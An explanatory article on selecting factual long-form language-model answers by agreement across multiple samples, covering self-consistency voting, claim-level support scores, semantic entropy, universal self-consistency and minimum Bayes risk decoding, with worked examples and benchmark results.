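# Selecting factual long-form answers by agreement across multiple samples

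## What does it mean to choose an answer by agreement between samples?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can give a different answer each time someone asks it the same question. Agreement methods collect several answers to one question, compare them, and keep the answer, or the individual statements, on which most of them agree. The hope is that facts the model learned reliably in training will recur across answers, while invented details will vary. Much of the methods' appeal is that the basic versions need no search engine, reference work or further training.

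The idea began with arithmetic problems, where comparing two answers means checking whether two numbers match. Biographies and explanations can't be compared this way, so much of the later work has been on finding another way to compare them.

### Where the differences come from

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. One token joins the text and the computation starts again. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product over its $n$ tokens:

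$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so in principle it gives the same answer every time. Sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. From here on, a "sample" means one complete answer drawn this way.

A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how random the draw is by raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to one. Suppose that after the words "she was born in" a model gives Aarhus 60%, Odense 30% and Copenhagen 10%. A temperature of 1 leaves those probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 they become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%, and at 2 they flatten to 47%, 33% and 19%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of Aarhus approaches 100%, which is why Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model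 Generation*, describe greedy decoding as sampling at temperature 0. Each random draw also affects every later one. Once "Odense" is in the text, the model generates the rest of the biography for someone from Odense.

Agreement methods need a moderate sampling temperature. If it is too low, the samples are nearly identical and comparing them reveals little, while too high a temperature makes the answers worse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.7 to 1.0 as the typical range.

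### A vote on final answers

The original method is self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, designed for problems that take several steps of reasoning. It builds on chain-of-thought prompting, in which worked examples in the prompt lead the model to write out its reasoning before its answer. Self-consistency samples many such chains for the same question, extracts the final answer from each, ignores the reasoning, and returns the answer that occurs most often. With $a_i$ as the final answer of the $i$-th of $m$ samples, the rule is

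$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

In one published example, a model is told that Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end, and is asked how far apart the stops are. Greedy decoding subtracted only 20 from 60, giving 40. One sampled chain of reasoning computed 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, which also gives 25. Majority voting selects 25 because the two sampled chains reach the same answer, even though their steps differ.

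On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5% to 74.4%. The answer with the most votes wins, even if it gets less than half of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* points out that the correct answer can win even if the model gives it only 30% of the time, provided the wrong answers are spread over many values.

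Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the length-adjusted probability that the model gave to that chain. Accuracy was 74.1%, almost the same as with an unweighted count, because the model gave right and wrong chains very similar probabilities. On a GPT-3 model, they also tried returning the single most probable sample, which improved accuracy much less than voting. The count of matching answers therefore held information that was missing from the model's probability for any one answer.

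The method depends on extracting an answer from each sample, a step that the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) writes into the formula as an explicit function. For arithmetic, Wang and colleagues took the first number after the words "The answer is". They acknowledged that this restricts the method to questions with a fixed set of possible answers, but suggested that it would also work for open-ended text, given a good measure of whether two answers agree or contradict each other.

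### Why the vote fails on a biography

Here are three samples a model might return when asked for a short biography of Ilse Marven, a fictional person.

- Sample 1: Ilse Marven was a Danish botanist, born in Aarhus in 1901. She studied mosses, taught in Uppsala and won the Linden Medal.
- Sample 2: Ilse Marven was a Danish botanist, born in Odense in 1901. She studied mosses, led an expedition to Greenland and won the Linden Medal.
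- Sample 3: The Danish botanist Ilse Marven, born in Aarhus, was a specialist in mosses. She received the Linden Medal and died in Oslo.

Suppose Marven came from Aarhus and led the Greenland expedition, but never taught in Uppsala, died somewhere other than Oslo, and lost the Linden Medal to a colleague.

A vote on these texts is a three-way tie, since each occurs once. Longer answers are even less likely to match exactly. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, counted about 35 separate facts in a typical biography by ChatGPT. Even if a model repeated each of 35 facts 95% of the time, independently of the others, a second sample would contain the full set only about one time in six. Differences in wording would make an exact match rarer still.

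Better matching of whole texts would not solve a second problem. Each Marven sample is partly true and partly false, so whichever one is chosen will contain errors. Splitting the text into sentences is not enough to fix this, because a single sentence can also be partly true and partly false. Min and colleagues found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, and the second sentence of Sample 1 contains one true statement and two false ones.

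Their solution was to use a smaller unit, the atomic claim (they call it an atomic fact). An atomic claim is a short statement of one piece of information that someone can check on its own. Together, the three samples contain ten atomic claims.

To compare claims across samples, a method also needs a test that doesn't depend on wording, usually entailment. A text entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the text is true. For example, "a specialist in mosses" entails "studied mosses", although the two phrases share only one word. In practice, a language model judges whether each sample entails a claim. The claim's support score is the share of samples that entail it.

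| Atomic claim | True? | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Support score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was Danish | Yes | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 3/3 |
| Was a botanist | Yes | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 3/3 |
| Studied mosses | Yes | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 3/3 |
| Won the Linden Medal | No | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 3/3 |
| Was born in Aarhus | Yes | ✓ | | ✓ | 2/3 |
| Was born in 1901 | Yes | ✓ | ✓ | | 2/3 |
| Led an expedition to Greenland | Yes | | ✓ | | 1/3 |
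| Was born in Odense | No | | ✓ | | 1/3 |
| Taught in Uppsala | No | ✓ | | | 1/3 |
| Died in Oslo | No | | | ✓ | 1/3 |

Aarhus and 1901 have the same score, although Sample 2 contradicts Aarhus and Sample 3 only leaves out the year. A plain support score treats contradictions and omissions alike, but a contradiction is surely a stronger reason for doubt.

### Measuring whether the result is any better

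Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that are true. Sample 1 has seven claims, five of them true, so its precision is 5/7, or 71%. Min and colleagues count a claim as true if a chosen source, such as Wikipedia, supports it, and they give every claim equal weight. They also note a weakness of the measure, that a model can raise its precision by writing less. For example, an answer that says only "Ilse Marven was a Danish botanist" scores 100%.

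Factual recall is meant to catch this by asking how many of the relevant true claims an answer contains. The trouble is the denominator. As *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains, nobody can usually list every claim that an ideal long answer should include. The common workaround is to fix a target number $K$ and give full marks to any answer with at least that many true claims. With $S$ true claims and $N$ false ones, *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the formulas as

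$$\text{Precision} = \frac{S}{S+N}, \qquad \text{Recall@}K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right)$$

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is twice their product divided by their sum, and it is zero if there are no true claims. With $K = 8$ for Marven, sample 1 has a recall of 5/8 and an F1@8 of 0.67. The one-line answer has perfect precision but a recall of 2/8, so its F1@8 is 0.40.

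Recall depends heavily on the target $K$. An answer with 64 true claims has a recall of 50% at $K = 128$ and 100% at $K = 32$, and researchers have used both targets. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) call fixed targets brittle, because the right number of facts depends on the question and on how much detail the reader wants. They instead build a list of reference facts from retrieved documents and count how many the answer covers. Recall then reflects which facts the answer contains, not only how many, but it also depends on which documents are retrieved.

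Three benchmarks recur in tests of agreement methods. The first, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), has 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false. "No comment" therefore passes, so a separate score measures whether the answer is informative. The original automatic judge was a GPT-3 model trained on human verdicts. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI has since withdrawn the underlying model, that some reference answers are wrong, and that the questions have leaked into training data. Later papers use other judges. *Integrative Decoding* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2024), for instance, has GPT-4 grade truthfulness and informativeness, then multiplies the two scores.

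The FActScore biographies test factual precision on 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. A model splits each biography into atomic claims, and a judge checks each claim against retrieved Wikipedia passages. (The "Biographies" test that Cheng and colleagues report is a different one, which asks for five achievements of each of 250 computer scientists.)

LongFact's 2,280 prompts cover 38 topics and ask for detailed answers, which often run past a thousand tokens. Scoring is again claim by claim. In the version Cheng and colleagues ran, one model split the answers into claims and GPT-4 judged each one. The recall target was 128.

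Scores can be compared between two methods tested in the same paper under the same judge, but not between papers, even on the same benchmark. Cheng and colleagues measured a precision of 90.0% for a LLaMA3 model on LongFact with greedy decoding, while Jafari and colleagues measured 35.9% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models and prompts differ somewhat, but most of the gap probably comes from the scoring rule. Jafari and colleagues accept a claim only if retrieved web pages support it, and far more claims lacked support than contradicted the evidence.

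Newer models also make far fewer errors on these prompts than the models in most of the agreement papers. In 2023, Min and colleagues found support for only 58% of ChatGPT's biographical claims. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI had o3 list the claims in each answer and check them with a web browser. The card's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* shows errors in 3.7% of gpt-5-thinking's claims on the FActScore prompts and 24.2% of o3's. With web access, the rates fell to 1.0% and 5.7%, as *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* shows. Looking things up removed roughly three quarters of the errors for both models, so agreement methods have the most to offer when a model can't do that. By July 2026, OpenAI was using harder material, and the factuality test in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) draws on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error.

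### Three ways to use agreement

The simplest approach is whole-answer selection, which returns one of the samples unchanged. Universal self-consistency, the method of Chen and colleagues, does this by giving the model all of its samples and prompting it to choose the one most consistent with the rest. The selected answer reads naturally because it hasn't been cut up and reassembled, but it also keeps all its errors. Each Marven biography contains two false claims, so the selected one will too.

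Claim filtering drops every claim whose support score falls below a threshold, and a synthesis step then writes a new answer from the remaining claims. With a threshold of two thirds, the result might read, "Ilse Marven was a Danish botanist, born in Aarhus in 1901, who studied mosses and won the Linden Medal." Five of its six claims are true, so its precision is 83%, higher than that of any of the three samples. Its F1@8 is 0.71, compared with 0.67 for the best sample. The filter also drops the Greenland expedition, which was true but appeared in only one sample.

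The third approach combines the samples while the model is still writing, without listing or scoring claims. In integrative decoding, Cheng and colleagues run several copies of the prompt in parallel, each with a different earlier sample attached, and choose each token from the pooled predictions. When the new biography reaches "born in", two of the copies should predict Aarhus and one Odense.

All three procedures would probably keep the false claim about the Linden Medal. Its support score is 3/3, the same as for the true claim "was a botanist", and nothing in the samples distinguishes the two.

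## Why would true claims recur and invented ones vary?

Agreement methods rely on the assumption that a model's probability concentrates on one answer when it has learned a fact and spreads over many plausible answers when it has not. The Linden Medal is a counterexample, so it matters how often the assumption holds and which kinds of claim break it.

### Why models guess, and why the guesses differ

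*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates the assumption with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model whose training data often mentions Messi will probably give "footballer" a high probability and "carpenter" a very low one. After "John Smith is a", dozens of professions could follow with similar probabilities, so whichever one the model samples is likely to be wrong.

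Invented dates also vary between samples. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* explains invented facts using the example of birthdays, which follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from regularities across millions of words, but it has to memorise each birthday because it can't work out one person's from everyone else's. The paper shows that, after the first stage of training, a model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training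 could teach it to answer "I don't know", but most benchmarks give no credit for that answer, so a model tuned to score well on them learns to guess.

This argument is only about how often models err, but the lack of a pattern should also make their errors vary. Each person has 364 possible wrong birthdays, and if nothing in the training data favours one of them, repeated guesses should land on different dates. The guesses may not spread evenly, since a model may default to a date such as 1 January.

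### From detecting errors to choosing claims

Researchers first used variation between samples to detect errors. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, sampled ten short answers to each question and grouped the answers that meant the same thing, counting two answers as equivalent if each entailed the other. They then computed the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how widely a probability distribution spreads:

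$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x) \log p(c \mid x)$$

Here $p(c \mid x)$ is the total probability of all the answers in group $c$. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 50%, "It's Paris" 40% and "London" 10%. If these count as three different answers, the entropy is 0.94. Merging the two that mean Paris reduces it to 0.33, which better reflects how little doubt there is.

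As assumed, the samples varied more in meaning when the model's answer was wrong. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the ten samples contained an average of 3.89 different meanings when the answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. The gap was smaller (1.77 against 1.27) on a test in which the model could read a passage containing the answer. The best temperature for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.5, a little below the usual range for agreement methods.

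Manakul and colleagues brought the idea to longer text a month later. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. Only 27% of the sentences were fully accurate. They then drew 20 more samples for each passage and had ChatGPT judge whether each sample supported each sentence. The averaged verdicts correlated at 0.78 with the human ratings of whole passages, while GPT-3's own token probabilities reached 0.58 at best. Even a crude check, which scored each sentence by the word that was rarest across the samples, reached 0.65. That check ignores meaning, so the invented details must have varied a lot.

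*LUQ* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the same assumption with a long answer about the pharaoh Ramesses IV. The samples agreed that he was the third pharaoh of the 20th Dynasty but gave different dates for his reign. Zhang and colleagues compared how much the samples for each biography disagreed with the biography's factual precision. The correlation ranged from −0.60 for GPT-4 to −0.85 for Gemini 1.0 Pro, so answers that varied more tended to be less accurate. Biographies of widely documented people were also more accurate and varied less, as Kalai and colleagues' argument about rare facts would suggest.

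Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, tested this more directly with short answers. They asked models the same factual question 100 times and checked the most frequent answer. For every model, the more often that answer occurred, the more likely it was to be right. For OpenAI's o1-preview, frequency roughly matched accuracy, so an answer that came up 70% of the time was right about 70% of the time. Each question had a single, indisputable answer, and they left open whether the ability to answer such questions carries over to long responses.

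Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), set out to detect only confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it changes with something irrelevant, such as the random seed used for sampling. For example, when asked about the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein (KRAS G12C) and sometimes a wrong one (KRAS G12D). They exclude errors that a model makes consistently because it learned them from bad data. Neither their method nor any other that only compares samples can detect those errors.

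### The support score

For long answers, the basic measurement is the support score from the Marven table. For a claim $s$ and $k$ samples $r_1, \dots, r_k$, the general formula is

$$f(s) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} P(r_i \text{ supports } s)$$

In *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs* (Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, 2024), a language model answers yes or no for each sample, so $P$ is 1 or 0. The alternative is an entailment classifier, a smaller model that reads a sample and a claim and gives probabilities for three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral. Neutral means that the sample neither implies the claim nor rules it out. If the entailment probabilities for five samples are 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the support score is 0.58. Yes-or-no answers would probably have given 3/5.

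### What a vote over five samples keeps

Suppose a method draws five samples and keeps a claim if at least three contain it. The draws are independent, and each contains the claim with probability $p$. The chance of keeping the claim is

$$P(\text{kept}) = \sum_{j=3}^{5} \binom{5}{j} p^j (1-p)^{5-j}$$

The table applies this to four kinds of claim, with a looser and a stricter threshold for comparison. The probabilities are illustrative.

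| Claim | Chance of appearing in one sample | Kept if in at least 2 of 5 | Kept if in at least 3 of 5 | Kept if in at least 4 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact the model knows | 0.7 | 97% | 84% | 53% |
| One birth year, guessed evenly among ten | 0.1 | 8% | 0.9% | 0.05% |
| Misconception | 0.9 | over 99% | over 99% | 92% |
| True detail that samples seldom mention | 0.2 | 26% | 6% | 0.7% |

The known fact is seven times as likely as the guessed year to appear in any one sample, but with a threshold of three, it is almost a hundred times as likely to be kept.

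The vote usually gets the other two rows wrong. It almost always keeps the misconception, and it drops the true detail 94% of the time. Changing the threshold doesn't solve either problem. If a claim must appear in four samples, the vote still keeps the misconception 92% of the time, but it keeps the known fact only about half the time. If a claim must appear in only two, the vote keeps the true detail about a quarter of the time, but it is roughly ten times as likely to keep the guessed year.

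Taking more samples doesn't fix this either. With 20 samples and the same 60% threshold, the known fact survives 89% of the time, a small improvement, but the misconception is practically certain to survive and the true detail's chance falls to about 1 in 10,000. The samples are independent only in the sense that one draw doesn't affect the next. They all come from the same model with the same probabilities, so extra draws only estimate $p$ more precisely, and $p$ is the wrong number to rely on for the misconception and the true detail.

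The 0.9% is the chance that one particular guessed birth year survives, which is the relevant figure when a method takes a claim from one answer and checks it against five others. A method that pools the claims from all five samples could keep any of the ten years. If each sample gives only one year, two years can't both appear in three of the five samples, so the chances for the ten years add up, and the chance that some guessed year survives is about 8.6%.

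The number of plausible alternatives matters even more. If a model splits evenly between two versions of the sotorasib answer, one of them must appear in at least three of five samples, and half the time it will be the wrong one. Voting should therefore work better on dates, names and titles than on details with only two or three likely values. Kalai and colleagues give an example in which the guesses barely varied. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, though the correct answer is 1.

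### Leaving a claim out is not denying it

The true detail fails the vote because the support score treats an omission like a contradiction, as the Marven table showed. The probability $p$ is really a product of two others:

$$p = P(\text{subject comes up}) \times P(\text{claim} \mid \text{subject comes up})$$

If the model always gets a true detail right but mentions it in only a fifth of its answers, that detail has $p$ = 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. If every answer mentions a birth year but the model guesses evenly among five options, each year has $p$ = 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. The two claims have the same expected support score, although the model is consistent about the detail and guesses the year.

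Omissions of this kind are common in biographies. When Farquhar and colleagues considered resampling a biography one sentence at a time, they found that the new sentence would often cover a different subject, such as the person's profession instead of their family. This variation reflected uncertainty about what to say next rather than about the facts.

One possible remedy is to use a classifier that labels contradictions. A method can then average the probability that a sample does *not* contradict the claim, instead of the probability that it entails the claim. In the Marven example, only Sample 2 mentions the Greenland expedition, but nothing in the other two contradicts it, so its support score is 1/3 and its non-contradiction score is 3/3. The false claim that she was born in Odense scores 1/3 on both measures, because the other two samples give Aarhus. Non-contradiction separates these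 two claims, but it also gives 3/3 to the invented teaching job in Uppsala, since no other sample mentions where she taught. Zhang and colleagues preferred entailment because a text that doesn't contradict a claim may simply be irrelevant to it.

Zhang and colleagues, and Manakul and colleagues in their classifier version, used a compromise that ignores the neutral label. Zhang and colleagues divide the entailment probability by the sum of the entailment and contradiction probabilities. This works well when a sample addresses the subject, but when it doesn't, both probabilities are tiny and their ratio means little. For example, if a classifier gives 2% to entailment, 1% to contradiction and 97% to neutral, the score is 0.67, even though the sample has almost nothing to do with the claim.

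Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim might answer, so that every new answer would address the same subject as the claim. They then sampled three new answers to each question and measured the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. This identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

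### How well the support score works in practice

Separate papers introduced these scoring methods and tested them on different models. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (February 2026) tested them on the same models and prompts. They used five models released in 2024 and 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model answered 500 FActScore prompts asking for a biography and 400 new prompts asking for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves or mountains. For every prompt, the researchers generated one original answer and ten separate samples to compare it with.

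Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into claims and checked each claim against the subject's Wikipedia article. Because Gemini was also one of the models under test, GPT-4o regraded a selection of the claims, and the two graders agreed on 89% to 92% of them. Depending on the model, 65% to 79% of the claims in the biographies and 68% to 74% of those in the science and geography answers were true.

The grading rule counts a claim as false if the Wikipedia article doesn't mention it, even if the claim is true. Obscure true details are likely to be missing from Wikipedia and to appear in few samples, so the rule may make low support look like a better sign of falsehood than it is.

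The main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The Marven table has six true claims and four false ones, which makes 24 pairs. The true claim has the higher support score in 15 pairs and ties in six, so the AUROC is (15 + 3)/24, or 0.75.

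This figure is realistic. The best claim-level method reached between 0.67 and 0.80, depending on the model and the prompts. The table gives the range across the five models for each type of score.

| Score | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment (the support score) | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Entailment, ignoring the neutral label | 0.68–0.79 | 0.65–0.70 |
| Non-contradiction | 0.63–0.73 | 0.62–0.66 |
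| Best graph-based score | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Best score from turning each claim into a question | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Model's stated confidence in the claim | 0.59–0.69 | 0.58–0.65 |
| Best sentence-level score | 0.65–0.72 | 0.57–0.67 |

An AUROC of 0.75 means that, given one true claim and one false claim, the score ranks the false one higher about a quarter of the time. That is well above chance but much less reliable than a fact-checker. The lower numbers for science and geography may be partly due to the grading. A model could consistently repeat a true fact about a chemical element, and the grader would mark it false because the element's Wikipedia article leaves it out.

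Entailment beat non-contradiction and the compromise score for every model on both sets of prompts. This is a little surprising, because entailment penalises a claim whenever a sample leaves it out. The likely explanation is that omissions are some evidence against a claim. If models tend to repeat the facts they know best and invent details that appear once, a claim's absence from nine samples out of ten is a reason to doubt it, even if none of them contradicts it. Entailment still penalises true details that few samples mention, but apparently too few of the rare claims are true for non-contradiction to do better.

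Bouchard and colleagues also averaged the claim scores within each answer to predict how accurate the whole answer was. Entailment again did better on biographies, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.73, but non-contradiction did better on science and geography for all five models (0.34 to 0.58, against 0.09 to 0.50). These correlations compare answers to different prompts, so they don't show whether either score could pick the best of several answers to one prompt.

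For every model, scoring whole sentences worked less well than scoring individual claims, because sentences often mix true and false claims. The answers contained about five claims per sentence, and only 35% to 53% of the sentences in the biographies counted as true.

Farquhar and colleagues' approach of turning claims into questions did much worse than the plain support score, although it should have had an advantage because it removes the problem of omission. Bouchard and colleagues attributed this to the small size of the claims. From "Katherine Ryan was an actor", a model might produce the question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" Ryan is also a comedian, writer and presenter, so different answers can all be right. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" avoids that problem but gives the answer away. A longer unit listing all her professions would make a better question. Farquhar and colleagues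 did use larger units, which probably explains part of their better results.

Jiang and colleagues proposed scoring claims with a graph that links each sample to every claim it entails. The number of links a claim has is its ordinary support score, but other measures also reflect which samples it is linked to. Closeness centrality, for instance, is higher when a claim is only a few links away from everything else in the graph, so support from a sample full of widely shared claims counts for more. In their tests, this gave an average relative improvement of 6.8% over existing methods on a related measure of accuracy. Bouchard and colleagues found almost no difference between graph-based scores and the ordinary support score, which had the highest AUROC in three of the ten combinations of model and prompt set and was within 0.01 of the best in the other seven.

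Going from one comparison sample to three raised the support score's AUROC by about 0.05 to 0.07. Beyond five samples, the gain was usually below 0.01. This fits the voting arithmetic, since extra samples reduce noise in the score but can't distinguish a misconception from a fact.

A score is well calibrated if claims scoring 0.8 are true about 80% of the time. Bouchard and colleagues measured the average gap between the scores and the actual share of true claims. For the support score, the gap was 0.10 to 0.15 on biographies and 0.14 to 0.17 on science and geography, so a score of 0.8 shouldn't be read as an 80% chance of being true. Wei and colleagues found a closer match for o1-preview on short answers. Some mismatch is expected in long answers, because a true detail can score low just from being left out of other samples.

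Poor calibration matters less for filtering, which only needs true claims to score higher than false ones. A threshold chosen on one set of prompts also worked fairly well on the other. For Llama 4, a threshold tuned on the science and geography prompts gave an F1 of 0.81 at identifying true claims in biographies, compared with 0.84 for one tuned on biographies.

The most practical result is that dropping the claims with the least support makes answers more accurate. For Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, removing the lower-scoring half raised the share of true claims from 0.72 to about 0.90. Accuracy also rose for the other models and on the other prompts, by varying amounts. Bouchard and colleagues warn that an answer rewritten from the remaining claims may sound more confident than it should, because readers no longer see the doubtful ones. Their software therefore reports every claim with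 its score, including the ones it removed.

The choice of subjects was also favourable to the method. For the science and geography prompts, Bouchard and colleagues chose the 100 subjects in each category with the longest Wikipedia articles. They caution that the results may not hold for obscure subjects, where models invent more claims and a reliable filter would be most useful.

Filtering raises accuracy but also discards many true claims. Of 100 claims made by Gemini, about 72 are true and 28 false. After filtering, 50 remain, of which about 45 are true and 5 false. The filter has removed 23 of the 28 false claims but also 27 of the 72 true ones, so more than half of the claims it removed were true.

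## How can one whole answer be picked from several?

Whole-answer selection requires finding the sample that agrees best with the others, which is difficult when no two match word for word. Some methods ask a language model to decide, while others calculate how similar the samples are.

### Asking the model to choose

Universal self-consistency has three steps:

1. The model answers the question several times at a temperature above zero. Chen and colleagues normally used eight samples, at a temperature of 0.6 for Google's PaLM 2-L and 1.0 for OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo.
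2. A program numbers the answers and pastes them all into a new prompt.
3. The prompt tells the same model to pick the most consistent response. The model replies with a number, and the program returns that answer.

The prompt doesn't define "consistent", so the model has to interpret it for each task. In one example, the question called for a list and every answer gave a different one, so an exact-match vote would have been a tie. The model picked the list whose entries appeared most often in the other answers. Chen and colleagues reasoned that comparing answers should be easier for a model than judging which one is correct.

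On TruthfulQA, PaLM 2-L's answers were truthful 62.1% of the time with greedy decoding and 67.7% with universal self-consistency. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the figure rose from 79.8% to 82.5%. A randomly chosen sample scored 62.9% for PaLM 2-L and 80.6% for gpt-3.5-turbo, so most of the gain came from selecting among the samples. Informativeness rose from 95.1% to 99.0% for PaLM 2-L and barely changed for gpt-3.5-turbo, so the selected answers weren't just evasive.

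On mathematics, universal self-consistency scored within one percentage point of ordinary voting for both models, and it didn't need a rule for extracting the final number. With PaLM 2-L on GSM8K, it scored 90.2%, compared with 90.4% for voting and 85.7% for greedy decoding. The two selection methods chose the same answer more often than either was correct. Many of their mismatches occurred when several answers tied for the most votes and each method picked a different one.

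Changing the instruction can also help. When Chen and colleagues asked for the most detailed summary instead of the most consistent one, the ROUGE-1 score on a set of government reports rose from 40.2 to 42.4. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person, not whether its details are true. The same instruction could therefore lead to a less accurate biography, because the most detailed sample may also contain the most made-up details.

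### Where the model's choice goes wrong

The accuracy of universal self-consistency on GSM8K fell when Chen and colleagues went from 8 samples to 16, even though more samples should make the majority clearer. They suggested that the model has trouble with long prompts and doesn't count well. Results on TruthfulQA kept improving with more samples, while those on one of the summarization benchmarks levelled off after five.

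Oh and Lee (2026), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, generated ten answers to each question and checked how often each method selected the most common one. With Llama 3.1 8B, universal self-consistency selected it 79.1% of the time on average across seven benchmarks. A random pick would have matched it 74.9% of the time, because most of the samples usually agreed. With the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 90.1% and 86.2%. These results make the close match with voting in the original tests less impressive, since a selector can often pick the majority answer without counting.

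All the samples also have to fit into one prompt. In *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) wanted to compare 30 answers of up to 1,024 tokens each, which could total more than 30,000 tokens. Llama 2's context window holds only 4,096 tokens, so they had to switch to Llama 3.1, whose window holds 128,000.

Language models can also favour answers because of where they appear in a prompt. Chen and colleagues shuffled the samples into five orders and found little effect on average scores, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points on TruthfulQA. The model could have picked different answers each time without changing the average much, and Chen and colleagues listed position bias as a problem for future work. Another drawback is that the model returns only its choice, with no equivalent of a vote count to show how strongly the samples agreed.

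Chen and colleagues calculated the score of a selector that always picked the best of the eight samples. On TruthfulQA it would have scored 93.8% for PaLM 2-L and 94.9% for gpt-3.5-turbo. Universal self-consistency achieved only about 18% of that selector's improvement over greedy decoding for each model. The true ceiling is probably somewhat lower, because the automatic judge sometimes rates a false answer as truthful, and a selector that follows the judge's scores gets credit for those answers. Even so, a truthful answer was often among the samples when the model picked a false one.

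### Choosing the sample most similar to the rest

Minimum Bayes risk decoding replaces the model's choice with a calculation. The idea comes from statistical decision theory, and researchers in machine translation used it long before chatbots existed. It treats every sample as a possible correct answer and returns the one that is closest to all of them on average:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1, \dots, y_N\}} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} u(y, y_j)$$

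Here $y_1, \dots, y_N$ are the samples and $u$ measures how similar two of them are. The "risk" in minimum Bayes risk is the expected loss from returning an answer that differs from the correct one, so minimising risk means maximising average similarity. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes the chosen sample as the medoid, the most central member of a set.

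Suppose we measure the similarity of any two of the three Marven biographies by dividing the number of claims they share by the number of distinct claims in the pair. Samples 1 and 2 share five of nine claims, Samples 1 and 3 share five of eight, and Samples 2 and 3 share four of nine. Sample 1's average similarity to the other two is 0.59, compared with 0.50 for Sample 2 and 0.53 for Sample 3, so the method returns Sample 1. Its precision is 71%, the same as Sample 2's and slightly better than Sample 3's 67%. Sample 1 still includes the invented job in Uppsala, which neither of the other samples mentions.

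*It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie et al., 2023) showed that ordinary self-consistency is a special case of this method. The similarity is 1 if two final answers match and 0 if they don't, so the answer with the most votes has the highest average similarity. The paper also pointed out that the candidates and the samples they are compared with can be different. The comparison samples should represent the full range of what the model might write, but the candidates only need to be good, so a method could draw the candidates at a lower temperature.

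The main task is choosing $u$. It can be a count of shared words, such as ROUGE, or a comparison of embeddings, which are lists of numbers produced by a model trained to give texts with similar meanings similar numbers. A language model can also score one answer using another as the reference. This compares only two answers at a time, so the whole set never has to fit into one prompt.

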